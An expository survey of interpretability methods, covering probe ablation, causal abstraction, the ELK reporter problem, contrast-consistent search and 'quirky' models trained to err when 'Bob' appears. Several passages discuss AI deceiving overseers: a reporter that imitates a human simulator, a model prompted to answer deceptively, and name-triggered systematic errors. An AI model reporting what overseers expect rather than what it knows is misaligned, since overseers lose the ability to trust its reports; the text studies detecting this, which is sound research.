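To test whether a network uses a property, many researchers remove only the direction their probe found for it. If behaviour changes a lot, they conclude that the network needs the property, and if it hardly changes, that the network doesn't. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the removal usually leaves the property in place.

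Jiang trained small four-layer networks of five designs, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. The networks had to track whether the number of ones in a string was odd or even (parity), how a series of swaps and rotations had rearranged three objects, or how deeply brackets were nested. After removing a probe's direction from the activations, Jiang trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy stayed at 100% for nesting depth in a transformer and went from 98.7% to 98.8% for parity in a Mamba network. In 58 of 60 networks, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 percentage points of the original's.

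Jiang explains this with a network that stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$. If the probe reads the first copy, removing that copy leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. The network will fail if its later layers read the first copy and behave as before if they read the second. Either way, the experiment hasn't tested what the network does without $y$, because the second copy remains.

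On parity and rearrangements, the networks depended heavily on the directions that Jiang removed, but removing only one did not show this. It reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%, which on its own looks like evidence that the networks did not use the property. Jiang then removed direction after direction, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where 1 means a fall to chance. The average loss was between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and design, while removing equally many random directions caused a loss of less than 0.04.

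Thorough removal can be hard to interpret. In the bracket networks, probes could still read some of the nesting depth after Jiang had removed 100 of the 128 dimensions, and removing that many at random was also very harmful. The comparison was clearer with 32 dimensions removed, where the transformer lost 0.83 from targeted removal and 0.04 from removing random directions.

One parity network, a Mamba, was an exception. After Jiang removed 23 directions from its last layer, a new probe was right 51.4% of the time, where chance is 50%, but the network still solved the task. The network plainly used the parity, since that is its final answer, so the information must have survived in a form that no linear probe could read, as XOR did in the toy network.

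A removal experiment therefore needs to measure both the change in behaviour and the accuracy of a new probe. The table shows what each combination of results supports, provided that removing random directions does much less harm.

| | A new linear probe fails | A new linear probe succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Behaviour changes** | The network needed something in the removed directions (parts of speech in BERT) | The network reads these directions, but the property was still available (AND in the toy network) |
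| **Behaviour stays the same** | The network does not need the property in linear form (XOR in the toy network) | Nothing about need, because the removal failed (parity, with one direction removed) |

Redundancy also affects features that researchers find without labels. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained one on GPT-2 small and looked for features that respond to particular names. The model had to complete sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object, and it normally scored the right name 3.73 points above the wrong one. Removing one name's feature lowered the score by 0.7, a change consistent with the name the feature responded to. But when Munigety removed fifteen such features together, the model still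 chose the right name in 98% of sentences. These features meet the criterion of use because they contribute to the answer, but the model can usually choose the right name without them. The features that distinguished names most sharply tended to have less effect on the output.

### Damage to other features

An ideal edit would change the target property completely and leave every other property alone. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) calls the first quality completeness and the second selectivity, which has nothing to do with Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. With both on a scale from 0 to 1, it defines an edit's reliability as their harmonic mean:

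$$\text{reliability} = \frac{2 \times \text{completeness} \times \text{selectivity}}{\text{completeness} + \text{selectivity}}.$$

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity but a completeness of 0, so its reliability is also 0. An edit with a completeness of 1 and a selectivity of 0.2 has a reliability of 0.33. Increasing one quality tends to reduce the other. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that a more powerful edit may do more collateral damage, making it hard to tell whether the network's behaviour changed because of the target property.

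*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) compares four methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Pythia-70M and finds that its own method changes the target property completely, with better reliability than the other three on nearly every set of tests. The scores come from additional trained probes, though, which measure whether the edit changed the target property and whether it disturbed others. The edit could therefore change a property that those probes can't detect without affecting the score.

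When a direction does affect behaviour, the effect may come from only a small part of what the direction contains. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) decomposed a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They then ranked the 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely each feature aligned with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. The top 200 features in each ranking had only 22 in common, though about 2 would be expected by chance.

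They then removed features from the activations. Removing 16 that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 changed it on 27%. Removing equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed it on about 6%, and removing random sets changed it on 1%. The features that ranked high only for the probe had a much larger effect on the probe's reading. A probe can therefore respond strongly to features that have little effect on the model's answers.

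The size of the contrast is less certain. Tiwari and colleagues excluded the features the model was most sensitive to from the probe-only sets, so those sets were already likely to have less effect. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the rest, the figures were 12.2% for shared features and 8.5% for probe-only ones.

It is also unclear what the shared features represent. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". The researchers conclude that the features carry evidence of truth. Features that simply favour the word "True" could have the same effect, so this result alone does not meet Christiano and colleagues' condition.

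### Activations that never occur naturally

An edit can produce activations that no input would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this is common across many methods. Such activations can be harmless, but they can also activate parts of the network that play no role in normal operation and so give misleading support to the hypothesis under test.

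A small change to the AND network produces this error. Without intervention, its third unit is always 0 or 1, so an output threshold of 0.3 works as well as 0.5. But removing the XOR direction sets the unit to 1/3 on two inputs. With the threshold at 0.3, the network answers 1 for both, and its four answers become 0, 1, 1, 1, the pattern for OR.

The answers changed because the edit gave the third unit a value it never otherwise has, and that value happened to be above the threshold. Because AND is OR with the XOR cases removed, a researcher could easily wrongly conclude that the network first computes OR and then uses XOR to correct it.

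Checking whether edited activations resemble natural ones helps to prevent such errors, as does requiring each edit to produce a specific result. The Othello edits included boards that could never occur, but across many positions they produced the moves that each altered board allowed. A match is also less likely to be luck when the edit is simple, because a sufficiently flexible mapping can pass causal tests trivially.

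### Testing a reporter for use

The result for a reporter also depends on which behaviour the researcher observes. The SmartVault's predictor outputs video. Suppose someone edits its activations until the human simulator's answer changes from "the diamond is there" to "the diamond is gone". The human simulator bases its answer on the predicted video, so the diamond would probably disappear from the video too. The human simulator would then pass the test, because the predictor uses its representation of what the camera will show.

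The direct translator would pass this test in ordinary cases, where moving the diamond changes the picture. But if the plan has corrupted the camera's memory, the video shows a diamond regardless of where the real one is, so editing the diamond's location in the predictor should leave the video unchanged. A researcher who knew about the corruption would expect this, but to anyone else the direct translator would seem to have found a feature that the predictor ignores.

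Another of Christiano and colleagues' signs of knowledge is that the same feature that tracks the fact must make the model's loss on the particular input lower than it would be if a different answer were correct. Once the camera's memory is corrupted, the diamond's location may no longer affect the loss. The corruption still affects it, because the predictor would otherwise forecast an empty room. Researchers could therefore test a reporter's answer about the camera more directly than its answer about the diamond. They could edit the activations to undo the corruption and check whether the diamond disappears from the predicted video.

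## Mappings flexible enough to find anything

Nanda and colleagues edited the board in Othello-GPT by pushing the network's activations. They could choose how far to push, but a linear probe set the direction, so they had little room to force a result. If researchers can use any function to map activations to concepts, they can make almost any description of a network come out true, and that description can also pass causal tests.

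### Interpretations that make the teacher right

In *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, posted on the Alignment Forum in November 2022, the user c.trout applies this worry to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues hope to train for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the post, c.trout grants that training will produce an honest translator, meaning a reporter that links words to parts of the predictor and answers according to whether the resulting sentence is true. But c.trout argues that this reporter can still misread the predictor completely.

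The argument uses truth in the logician's sense, which is always relative to an interpretation. An interpretation has a domain, which is the collection of things the sentences can be about. It assigns one of these things to each name and a set of them to each predicate. Under an interpretation $I$, "the diamond is in the vault" is true if

$$I(\text{diamond}) \in I(\text{in the vault}).$$

In logic, a model of a set of sentences is an interpretation that makes them all true. This sense of "model" is unrelated to the one in machine learning.

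For c.trout, the domain is the predictor's network and the sentences are the teacher's answers. Training is then a search for any interpretation that makes those answers true. The intended interpretation maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the diamond, but there can be many others. Suppose the vault also contains a box of eggs, and in every training case the robber takes both or neither. An interpretation that maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the eggs also makes every training answer true, but it fails when a robber takes the diamond and leaves the eggs.

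More varied training cases would expose this dictionary, as c.trout accepts. But some scrambled dictionaries would fit any number of cases, because they reassign names and predicates together so that every sentence keeps its truth value. These dictionaries give correct answers but would mislead anyone who wants to know which activations represent the diamond.

More training cases wouldn't expose a reporter that builds a new interpretation for each answer. The post calls this a Gödelizer, after Kurt Gödel, who proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic has a model. It works in two steps:

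1. Work out what the teacher would answer.
2. Search for an interpretation of the network that makes this answer true.

When a plan corrupts the SmartVault's camera, the teacher would say the diamond is still there. A Gödelizer could map "diamond" to the predictor's representation of the picture of the diamond, and "in the vault" to being visible on the screen. Its answer would then be "true" and the same as the human simulator's.

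Training may never produce a Gödelizer. The human simulator gets the same answers without the second step, and c.trout concedes that the example looks contrived. The post suggests that a reporter might learn to generate fitting interpretations without first modelling the teacher, but leaves this as a question for research.

Nothing in training corrects a misreading of the network, because training compares the reporter's answers only with the teacher's. People who build a dictionary between two human languages have already translated phrases to work from, and both languages constrain the result. But the predictor's "language" has no phrases with known meanings, so training can treat the network "like putty", as c.trout puts it. The post's remedy is to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts.

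### Rocks that run every program

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about when a physical object carries out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, a list of states with rules for which state follows which. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implements the word processor Wordstar. Shagrir points out in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that if they are right, a person and a rock have the same functional organisation.

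Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out Putnam's proof using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Light and gravity from its changing surroundings affect the rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Putnam divides the seven minutes into stages $s_1$ to $s_7$ and picks an automaton that alternates between states A and B. He then defines A as "$s_1$, $s_3$, $s_5$ or $s_7$" and B as "$s_2$, $s_4$ or $s_6$". Under this mapping the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton, because the mapping is drawn up after the states are known.

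Chalmers replies that an implementation must also support counterfactuals. If the rock were in any state that maps to A, however it got there, it would have to move to a state that maps to B. Putnam's mapping doesn't ensure this. Slightly different surroundings would have put the rock into states the mapping doesn't cover, and the mapping also leaves out any state of the automaton that didn't come up during those seven minutes. It reproduces only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run, and not the automaton's rules. Bishop's (2002) rejoinder, *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends only the weaker claim that every open system implements such a trace over a finite time. A trace is not enough to explain a neural network, because it is like a readout that fits its training cases but has no known connection to anything else the network does.

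Chalmers himself shows that requiring counterfactuals is not enough either. Suppose a system has an input memory, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, and a dial, which can be set to any of many positions and stays there. We can map each memory state to the state the automaton would be in after those inputs, and use other dial positions for any states still missing. Every counterfactual then holds, so the system implements every automaton with the same inputs and outputs. For example, if such a system always outputs zero, it implements an automaton that tests whether a number is prime and then outputs zero whatever the result.

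Different texts give a language model different activations, so the model contains something like a memory of its input. A sufficiently flexible mapping could therefore match each text's activations to whatever state an algorithm would have reached for that text.

Chalmers solves this by describing computations as automata whose states have several components, and requiring a separate physical region for each component. The components must be able to vary independently, and every combination of their values must lead to the right next state. An input memory could satisfy this only if every component recorded the previous state of all the others. With three components, the system would triple in size at each step and be about $5 \times 10^{47}$ times larger after 100 steps. No real system does this, but Chalmers wanted to exclude even the logical possibility. He suggested requiring a uniform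 mechanism behind each transition, but did not work out exactly what that would mean.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interpretability researchers have a related test called causal abstraction. Under this test, an algorithm describes a network if changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms gives the same outcome as translating first and then making the corresponding change to the algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) states roughly this condition.

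In practice the translation is an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into an equally long list of new numbers. The researcher reserves some entries in the list for a variable $v$ of the algorithm and tests the map as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input $x$ and a source input $x^*$, and apply $\phi$ to the activations from each.
2. Copy the entries reserved for $v$ from the source's list into the base's list.
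3. Turn the altered list back into activations with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the remaining layers.
4. Check whether the answer is the one the algorithm gives for $x$ when $v$ has the value it takes for $x^*$.

In one task, the input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. One possible algorithm first computes $v$, whether the first pair matches. If both pairs in the base input match, the answer is yes, but copying $v$ from a source input whose first pair doesn't match should change it to no.

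Researchers usually keep the network's weights fixed and train $\phi$ to make as many of these answers as possible correct. Its score on held-out pairs of inputs is called interchange intervention accuracy. Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score depends on the original output layers. But the target answers come from the algorithm, so training could fit $\phi$ to an algorithm that the network does not follow.

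### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, this test places almost no limit on which algorithm matches a network. Their theorem has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
2. Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
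3. At every layer, there are activations that would produce each possible answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the second assumption for language models, and Sutter and colleagues prove a version for transformers with random weights. The third can fail in theory, because some language models may be unable to give certain tokens the highest score, but this seems rare in practice. The fifth restricts "any algorithm" to algorithms that give the same final answers as the network, so the theorem does not imply that a network computing AND also implements XOR. The theorem concerns the steps leading to the answer, which an interpretation is supposed to reveal.

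The proof builds a map $\phi$ in two parts. There are only countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so $\phi$ can turn each layer's activations into a list in which every entry identifies the whole original state. Each entry is then an input memory from which the algorithm's variables can be looked up. Copying an entry from one run into another usually creates a list that no ordinary input produces. The second part defines $\phi^{-1}$ on these lists. Their entries determine what the algorithm should answer, so $\phi^{-1}$ sends each list to unused activations from which the network gives that answer.

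The map therefore contains the algorithm's answers to every possible test, and the later layers only pass them on. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls the theorem an even stronger triviality argument than those in the earlier philosophical debate. It is stronger because it meets the kind of causal and counterfactual conditions that philosophers had expected to block such arguments.

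A map that exists in theory may be impossible to learn, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They compared linear maps with nonlinear ones made from invertible neural networks. For the matching task, they used a small three-layer network with over 99% accuracy. With linear maps, accuracy for the algorithms that compute whether pairs match fell substantially at the third layer, which could suggest that the network no longer stores those results there. With nonlinear maps, accuracy for these algorithms was almost perfect at every layer. The most complex map also scored over 80% on a network with random weights.

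They then gave language models sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, the order of the names. Only the two largest of four Pythia models learned the task. Nonlinear maps aligned the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random. These networks violate the fifth assumption, so the experiments cover cases the theorem does not. As with probes, a match that also appears with random weights is no evidence of what training added.

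Every kind of map failed on one algorithm, which copied the first object and then computed the answer in a single step. Accuracy stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. When trained on 1.28 million examples, the nonlinear map did not exceed 55% even on those examples. When trained on only 1,000, it reached over 99% on them, probably by memorising. The network kept the first object distinguishable, so the map was probably too small to learn the complicated function the proof requires.

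### Linear maps

The obvious restriction is to allow only linear maps, which cannot store an arbitrary table of answers. This makes sense if networks encode concepts along directions in their activations, as many researchers believe. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss them. A method that allows only linear maps also can't test whether networks encode concepts linearly, because it assumes they do.

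Linearity does not guarantee a correct interpretation either. The small AND network has three hidden units, $h = (x_1, x_2, x_1x_2)$, and its output layer checks only whether the third is above 0.5. Consider an algorithm that reaches the same answers by a detour. It computes $v$, the XOR of the inputs, and returns 1 if at least one input is on and $v$ is 0. The following map is linear and invertible:

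$$\phi(h) = (h_1 + h_2 - 2h_3,\;\; h_1 - h_2,\;\; h_3 - 2h_1).$$

Its first entry is the output of the XOR head. Raising this entry by 1 while keeping the other two fixed adds $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac12, -1)$ to the hidden units. The table shows the results when the copied XOR value differs from the base input's.

| Base input | XOR copied in | Altered hidden units | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
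|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | (−1/2, −1/2, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | (1/2, 3/2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | (3/2, 1/2, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | 0 | 0 |

If the copied value is the same, nothing changes, so the map passes the test for all 16 pairs of inputs. But the map, not the network, computes the XOR, and the edits work only because they also change the value of the third unit, which holds the answer.

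Allowing only rotations, which preserve lengths and angles, would block this example. A rotation has to change a value along the same direction it reads it from, so replacing one value of XOR with the other moves the third unit by only 1/3, which gives the wrong answer in three of the four rows. But *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that rotations can mislead too. Its example is a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number and has an extra neuron with no effect on its output. A direction halfway between this neuron and the direction for number can make the subject's gender appear to control whether the verb is plural, because the neuron supplies the apparent information about gender while the number direction changes the verb.

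### Simple maps

Preferring simpler maps is less rigid than insisting on linear ones, and it counts against a map that has to memorise the algorithm's answers. But it is hard to decide how much complexity to accept for a given gain in accuracy. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide, and they note that the debate over probe size never produced one. Chalmers had the same trouble with Putnam's rock. He declined to dismiss its states as unnatural because he saw no objective line between natural and unnatural states.

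Comparing networks avoids some of this problem. On Pythia-410M, a nonlinear map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout training, even at the start, when the weights were random. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on, and linear maps roughly followed the model's own performance. The complexity needed for a good match fell as the model learned the task. This drop is better evidence than the final accuracy of any one map, and to measure it we only have to rank the maps by complexity, without fixing a limit. However, linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even they may have learned part of the task.

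### One mapping for every question

A Gödelizer can give "diamond" a new meaning each time it answers. Requiring one mapping for all questions rules this out. Translation itself requires a single mapping, because if a word's meaning changes to suit each answer, we can't learn anything from the answers about the thing the word is supposed to refer to. Penalising the reporter for computation time would help, since reusing an interpretation saves work, but c.trout doubts that this would make a reporter use only one.

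The requirement is easy to satisfy trivially, because any collection of separate rules can be written as one function that first checks which rule applies. Putnam's definitions of A and B stay the same for the whole seven minutes, and the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof is a single function. To rule anything out, the requirement must apply to the parts of the mapping. "Diamond" should refer to the same feature in "is the diamond in the vault?" and "is the diamond in the robber's bag?", just as Chalmers ties each component of a computation to its own physical region.

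That can be too strict. Chalmers points out that a computer with virtual memory may store the same value in different places at different times, with a pointer to its current location. A network might likewise represent the diamond differently in different situations, and a correct translator would have to track those changes. The rule for finding the right feature needs to come from something the network itself uses, as a computer uses its pointers. Otherwise, the rule is another way to choose the answer first and then find a feature that matches it.

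### Success on new inputs

The map in the proof depends on knowing every input and every answer in advance. Sutter and colleagues call this an extreme form of overfitting, and their theorem does not show that anyone could learn such a map from limited data. Testing on new inputs is the most natural restriction, because an explanation of how a network works should hold for inputs that weren't used to build it.

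Accuracy depends heavily on how new the test inputs are. The perfect scores on random language models came from held-out sentences, so ordinary testing did not reveal the problem. When Sutter and colleagues trained the mapping on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The mapping had apparently learned to handle particular names rather than a general rule about their order.

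New inputs help less for the SmartVault. Testing a reporter on unfamiliar rooms, robbers and objects would expose the dictionary that confuses diamonds with eggs, but not the human simulator, which applies the same method to every video and has no memorised mapping that could fail.

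## Reporting what the network represents, or predicting what is true

Researchers usually test a readout on new inputs by comparing it with the facts, but an explanation of a network has to match the network, including its mistakes. If Othello-GPT represents a disc incorrectly and then predicts an illegal move, a readout that explains the move should show the disc as the network represents it. A readout that shows the real board would misdescribe the network, even though it would be right about the game.

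### Where the two aims come apart

Suppose someone asks a language model for the capital of Australia. One kind of readout predicts whether the model's answer is true, and another predicts whether the model believes it.

| Model believes | Model answers | Is the answer true? | Does the model believe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | Yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | Yes |
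| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | No |

The two readouts agree whenever the model is right about the capital, even if it lies, and disagree whenever it is mistaken.

Training a probe on true labels therefore pushes it away from the model's beliefs wherever those beliefs are wrong. If a model is right about 980 of 1,000 yes-or-no facts, a perfect report of its beliefs is 98% accurate. A probe with 99% accuracy must misreport at least 10 beliefs, because it gives the true answer on at least 10 of the 20 facts the model has wrong. Above 98%, the minimum number of misreported beliefs rises with the probe's accuracy.

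### Harding's criteria for representation

Philosophers of cognitive science have long held that a representation must be able to be wrong. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns this idea into one of three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
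- **Use:** the network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

A probe with a low enough error on held-out examples satisfies the information criterion. The use criterion requires that an edit which makes probes less certain about the property, but leaves other properties alone, also makes the network's output worse in a way that fits the property. For example, a model that continues "the man with the children" might give "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If the edit removes information about whether the subject is singular, these probabilities should move towards 50% each. A switch from "is" to "was" would not count, because both verbs are singular.

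Nobody knows exactly how a network's later layers decode a property, so Harding treats probes as stand-ins for them. The edit has to work for every successful probe that could plausibly decode the property in a similar way to those layers.

The test for misrepresentation starts from an input that the network gets wrong. Let $p$ be the true label, written as a probability distribution, $g$ a probe and $a$ an edit to the activations $h$. The edit must move the probe's prediction closer to the truth,

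$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(a(h))\big) < \mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\|\, g(h)\big),$$

where KL measures how far a prediction is from the true label. The edit must again leave other properties alone. If the network's output improves in the expected way, the original activations misrepresented the property.

In an invented example, BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room." A researcher suspects that BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher edits the activations until probes classify the word as a noun. If the researcher is right, BERT should be more likely to accept the sentence after the edit.

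The inequality can hold only if the probe's prediction was imperfect before the edit, so a perfectly accurate probe could never reveal a misrepresentation. If the probe already assigns probability 1 to "waltzes" being a noun, for example, the edit has nothing to correct, even though BERT may still be treating the word as a verb.

Some philosophers consider this criterion unnecessary. *Representation in large language models* leaves it out, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not explain anything by themselves. It also objects that Harding's criteria apply only relative to a particular task, which makes claims about representation less general. Even if misrepresentation does not belong in the definition, it is useful for testing a readout, because it covers the cases in which what the network represents differs from the facts.

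### Four standards for belief

A representation of belief has to meet more demands than a representation of part of speech, because a model could have beliefs about any subject. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) look for an internal mark that distinguishes the sentences a model treats as true and that the model uses to produce its output. They propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

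| Standard | Requirement | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where the model should have true beliefs | Other properties, such as being widely believed, coincide with truth on these subjects |
| Coherence | The beliefs are logically consistent, survive rewording and extend to combined sentences | Many other features are just as consistent |
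| Uniformity | One method of decoding works for every subject | Models may mark truth differently in different kinds of sentence |
| Use | The model relies on the representation as it would on a belief | The effect of a belief depends on what else the model is doing |

They start with true beliefs for a practical reason. Someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language would start with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assume that the speaker is right about them. This approach excludes disputed claims such as "humans have free will" from the test data, although people may especially want to know what a model believes about them.

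Accuracy alone has already misled researchers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", from false ones. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix this. The probes had apparently found a property that matches truth only in sentences without a "not".

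There is also some evidence against uniformity. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction that separates true from false sentences about cities can differ between positive and negative sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein regard this as weak evidence, because a better decoding method might find a pattern that covers both.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher could edit the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that the model treats the sentence as false. The model might then recommend a newspaper instead of an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Such effects are harder to predict than Othello moves. True beliefs help a model both inform and deceive people, so the same edit could affect an honest model and a deceptive one very differently.

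Herrmann and Levinstein think Harding's misrepresentation criterion adds nothing here, since anything that can mark a sentence as true can also mark it wrongly. But their accuracy standard applies only where researchers expect belief and truth to coincide, so researchers have to use the other three standards to distinguish a readout of belief from a readout of truth.

### Searching for beliefs without labels

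Coherence has the advantage that nobody needs to know the facts to test it. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model should not believe both that it is even and that it is odd. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, built a training method on this idea, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It works as follows:

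1. Turn each yes-or-no question $q_i$ into two texts, $x_i^+$ with the answer "Yes" and $x_i^-$ with the answer "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and collect the activations. Subtract the average for all "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts, so that a probe cannot simply detect the last word.
3. Train a linear probe $p$, which gives each text a probability of being true, to minimise

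$$L_{\text{CCS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p(x_i^+) - (1 - p(x_i^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x_i^+),\, p(x_i^-)\}^2\Big).$$

4. Answer a question by averaging $p(x_i^+)$ and $1 - p(x_i^-)$, and say "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve this by giving every text a probability of 0.5, so the second term is smaller when the probe gives one answer a probability near 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

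The loss does not determine which side of 0.5 means "Yes". Burns and colleagues chose the side that gave the higher accuracy in their evaluations. This requires labels, though they describe a way to avoid needing them in principle.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after an adjustment that made both answers equally common. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. CCS also transferred between tasks, averaging 71.8% on other datasets after training only on Amazon product reviews.

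The most suggestive result came when Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by putting a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. It looks as if UnifiedQA still represented the right answers while it gave wrong ones. However, a series of correctly answered questions affected the models in much the same way, so the unusual format, rather than the false answers, may have caused the drop.

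Burns and colleagues themselves ask in what sense CCS finds truth, given that it simply finds a direction with high accuracy. They also tested a simpler method, which gives further reason for doubt. For each question, they subtracted the activations for "No" from those for "Yes", then took the direction along which these differences varied most. This method was 70.1% accurate even though it ignores the consistency condition.

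### Any feature can be consistent

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the condition does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no feature $h$ of the questions, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. Write $h(q)$ as 1 or 0 and define a probe by

$$p(x^+) = h(q), \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h(q).$$

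Substituting this into the two terms of the loss gives

$$\big[h(q) - (1 - (1 - h(q)))\big]^2 = 0, \qquad \min\{h(q),\, 1 - h(q)\}^2 = 0.$$

The loss is zero, the lowest possible value, and the probe's answers are exactly the values of $h$.

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. For any probe and any other way of answering the questions, there is a new probe that gives those other answers and has the same loss. Where the two sets of answers agree, the new probe keeps the original probabilities. Where they disagree, it replaces both probabilities in the pair with 1 minus their value. If a pair didn't add up to 1, its sum is still off by the same amount. The confidence term also stays the same once it scores probabilities near 0 and near 1 alike, a correction that Farquhar and colleagues make to the original formula.

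These proofs do not show that training will find such probes, or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights. They compared CCS with two standard methods for finding groups in unlabelled data. The task was to decide whether film reviews were positive.

In one experiment, each prompt ended with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. All three methods fell to 50% accuracy on the reviews. The two grouping methods detected the random word instead, and so did many of the 50 runs of CCS, which differed only in the probe's starting weights.

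A more realistic version inserted "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. All three methods now detected Alice's opinion and failed to classify the review. Probes trained on labels did well in every experiment, so the information about the review was still in the activations.

The remaining case is closer to the human simulator, because Alice never gave an opinion on the text being classified. The task was to name a text's topic. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except on texts about companies, which she got wrong because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS runs gave the answer Alice would have given. Those runs did well on other topics, so they had not failed at the task in general. The two grouping methods remained accurate in this case.

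Perhaps none of these probes found a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when the text includes Alice's opinion, a probe could get the same results by checking whether her word matches the last word of the prompt. A probe that did this would not be detecting the model's own judgement of the review either.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that adding more consistency conditions would help. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe would help a model predict text from the internet, and each of these sets of beliefs may be fairly consistent. The beliefs of the people who watch the SmartVault's cameras may be consistent too. Labels can rule out Alice's opinion where she is known to be wrong, but they record what is true rather than what the model believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that no well-defined procedure exists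 for establishing what a model believes.

### Models trained to err for Bob

One response is to build models whose output and knowledge are likely to differ. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". When checking addition for Bob, for instance, a model should accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high, as in 30 + 12 = 52. They trained eight language models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 quirky models.

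The researchers trained linear probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The correct answer and the model's output are the same on Alice's prompts, so training could produce a probe for either. The two often differ on Bob's prompts. In the hardest test, the researchers trained the probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's.

From each probe's score $s$, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, Mallen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between Bob and Alice it had recovered:

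$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{s - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{floor}}}.$$

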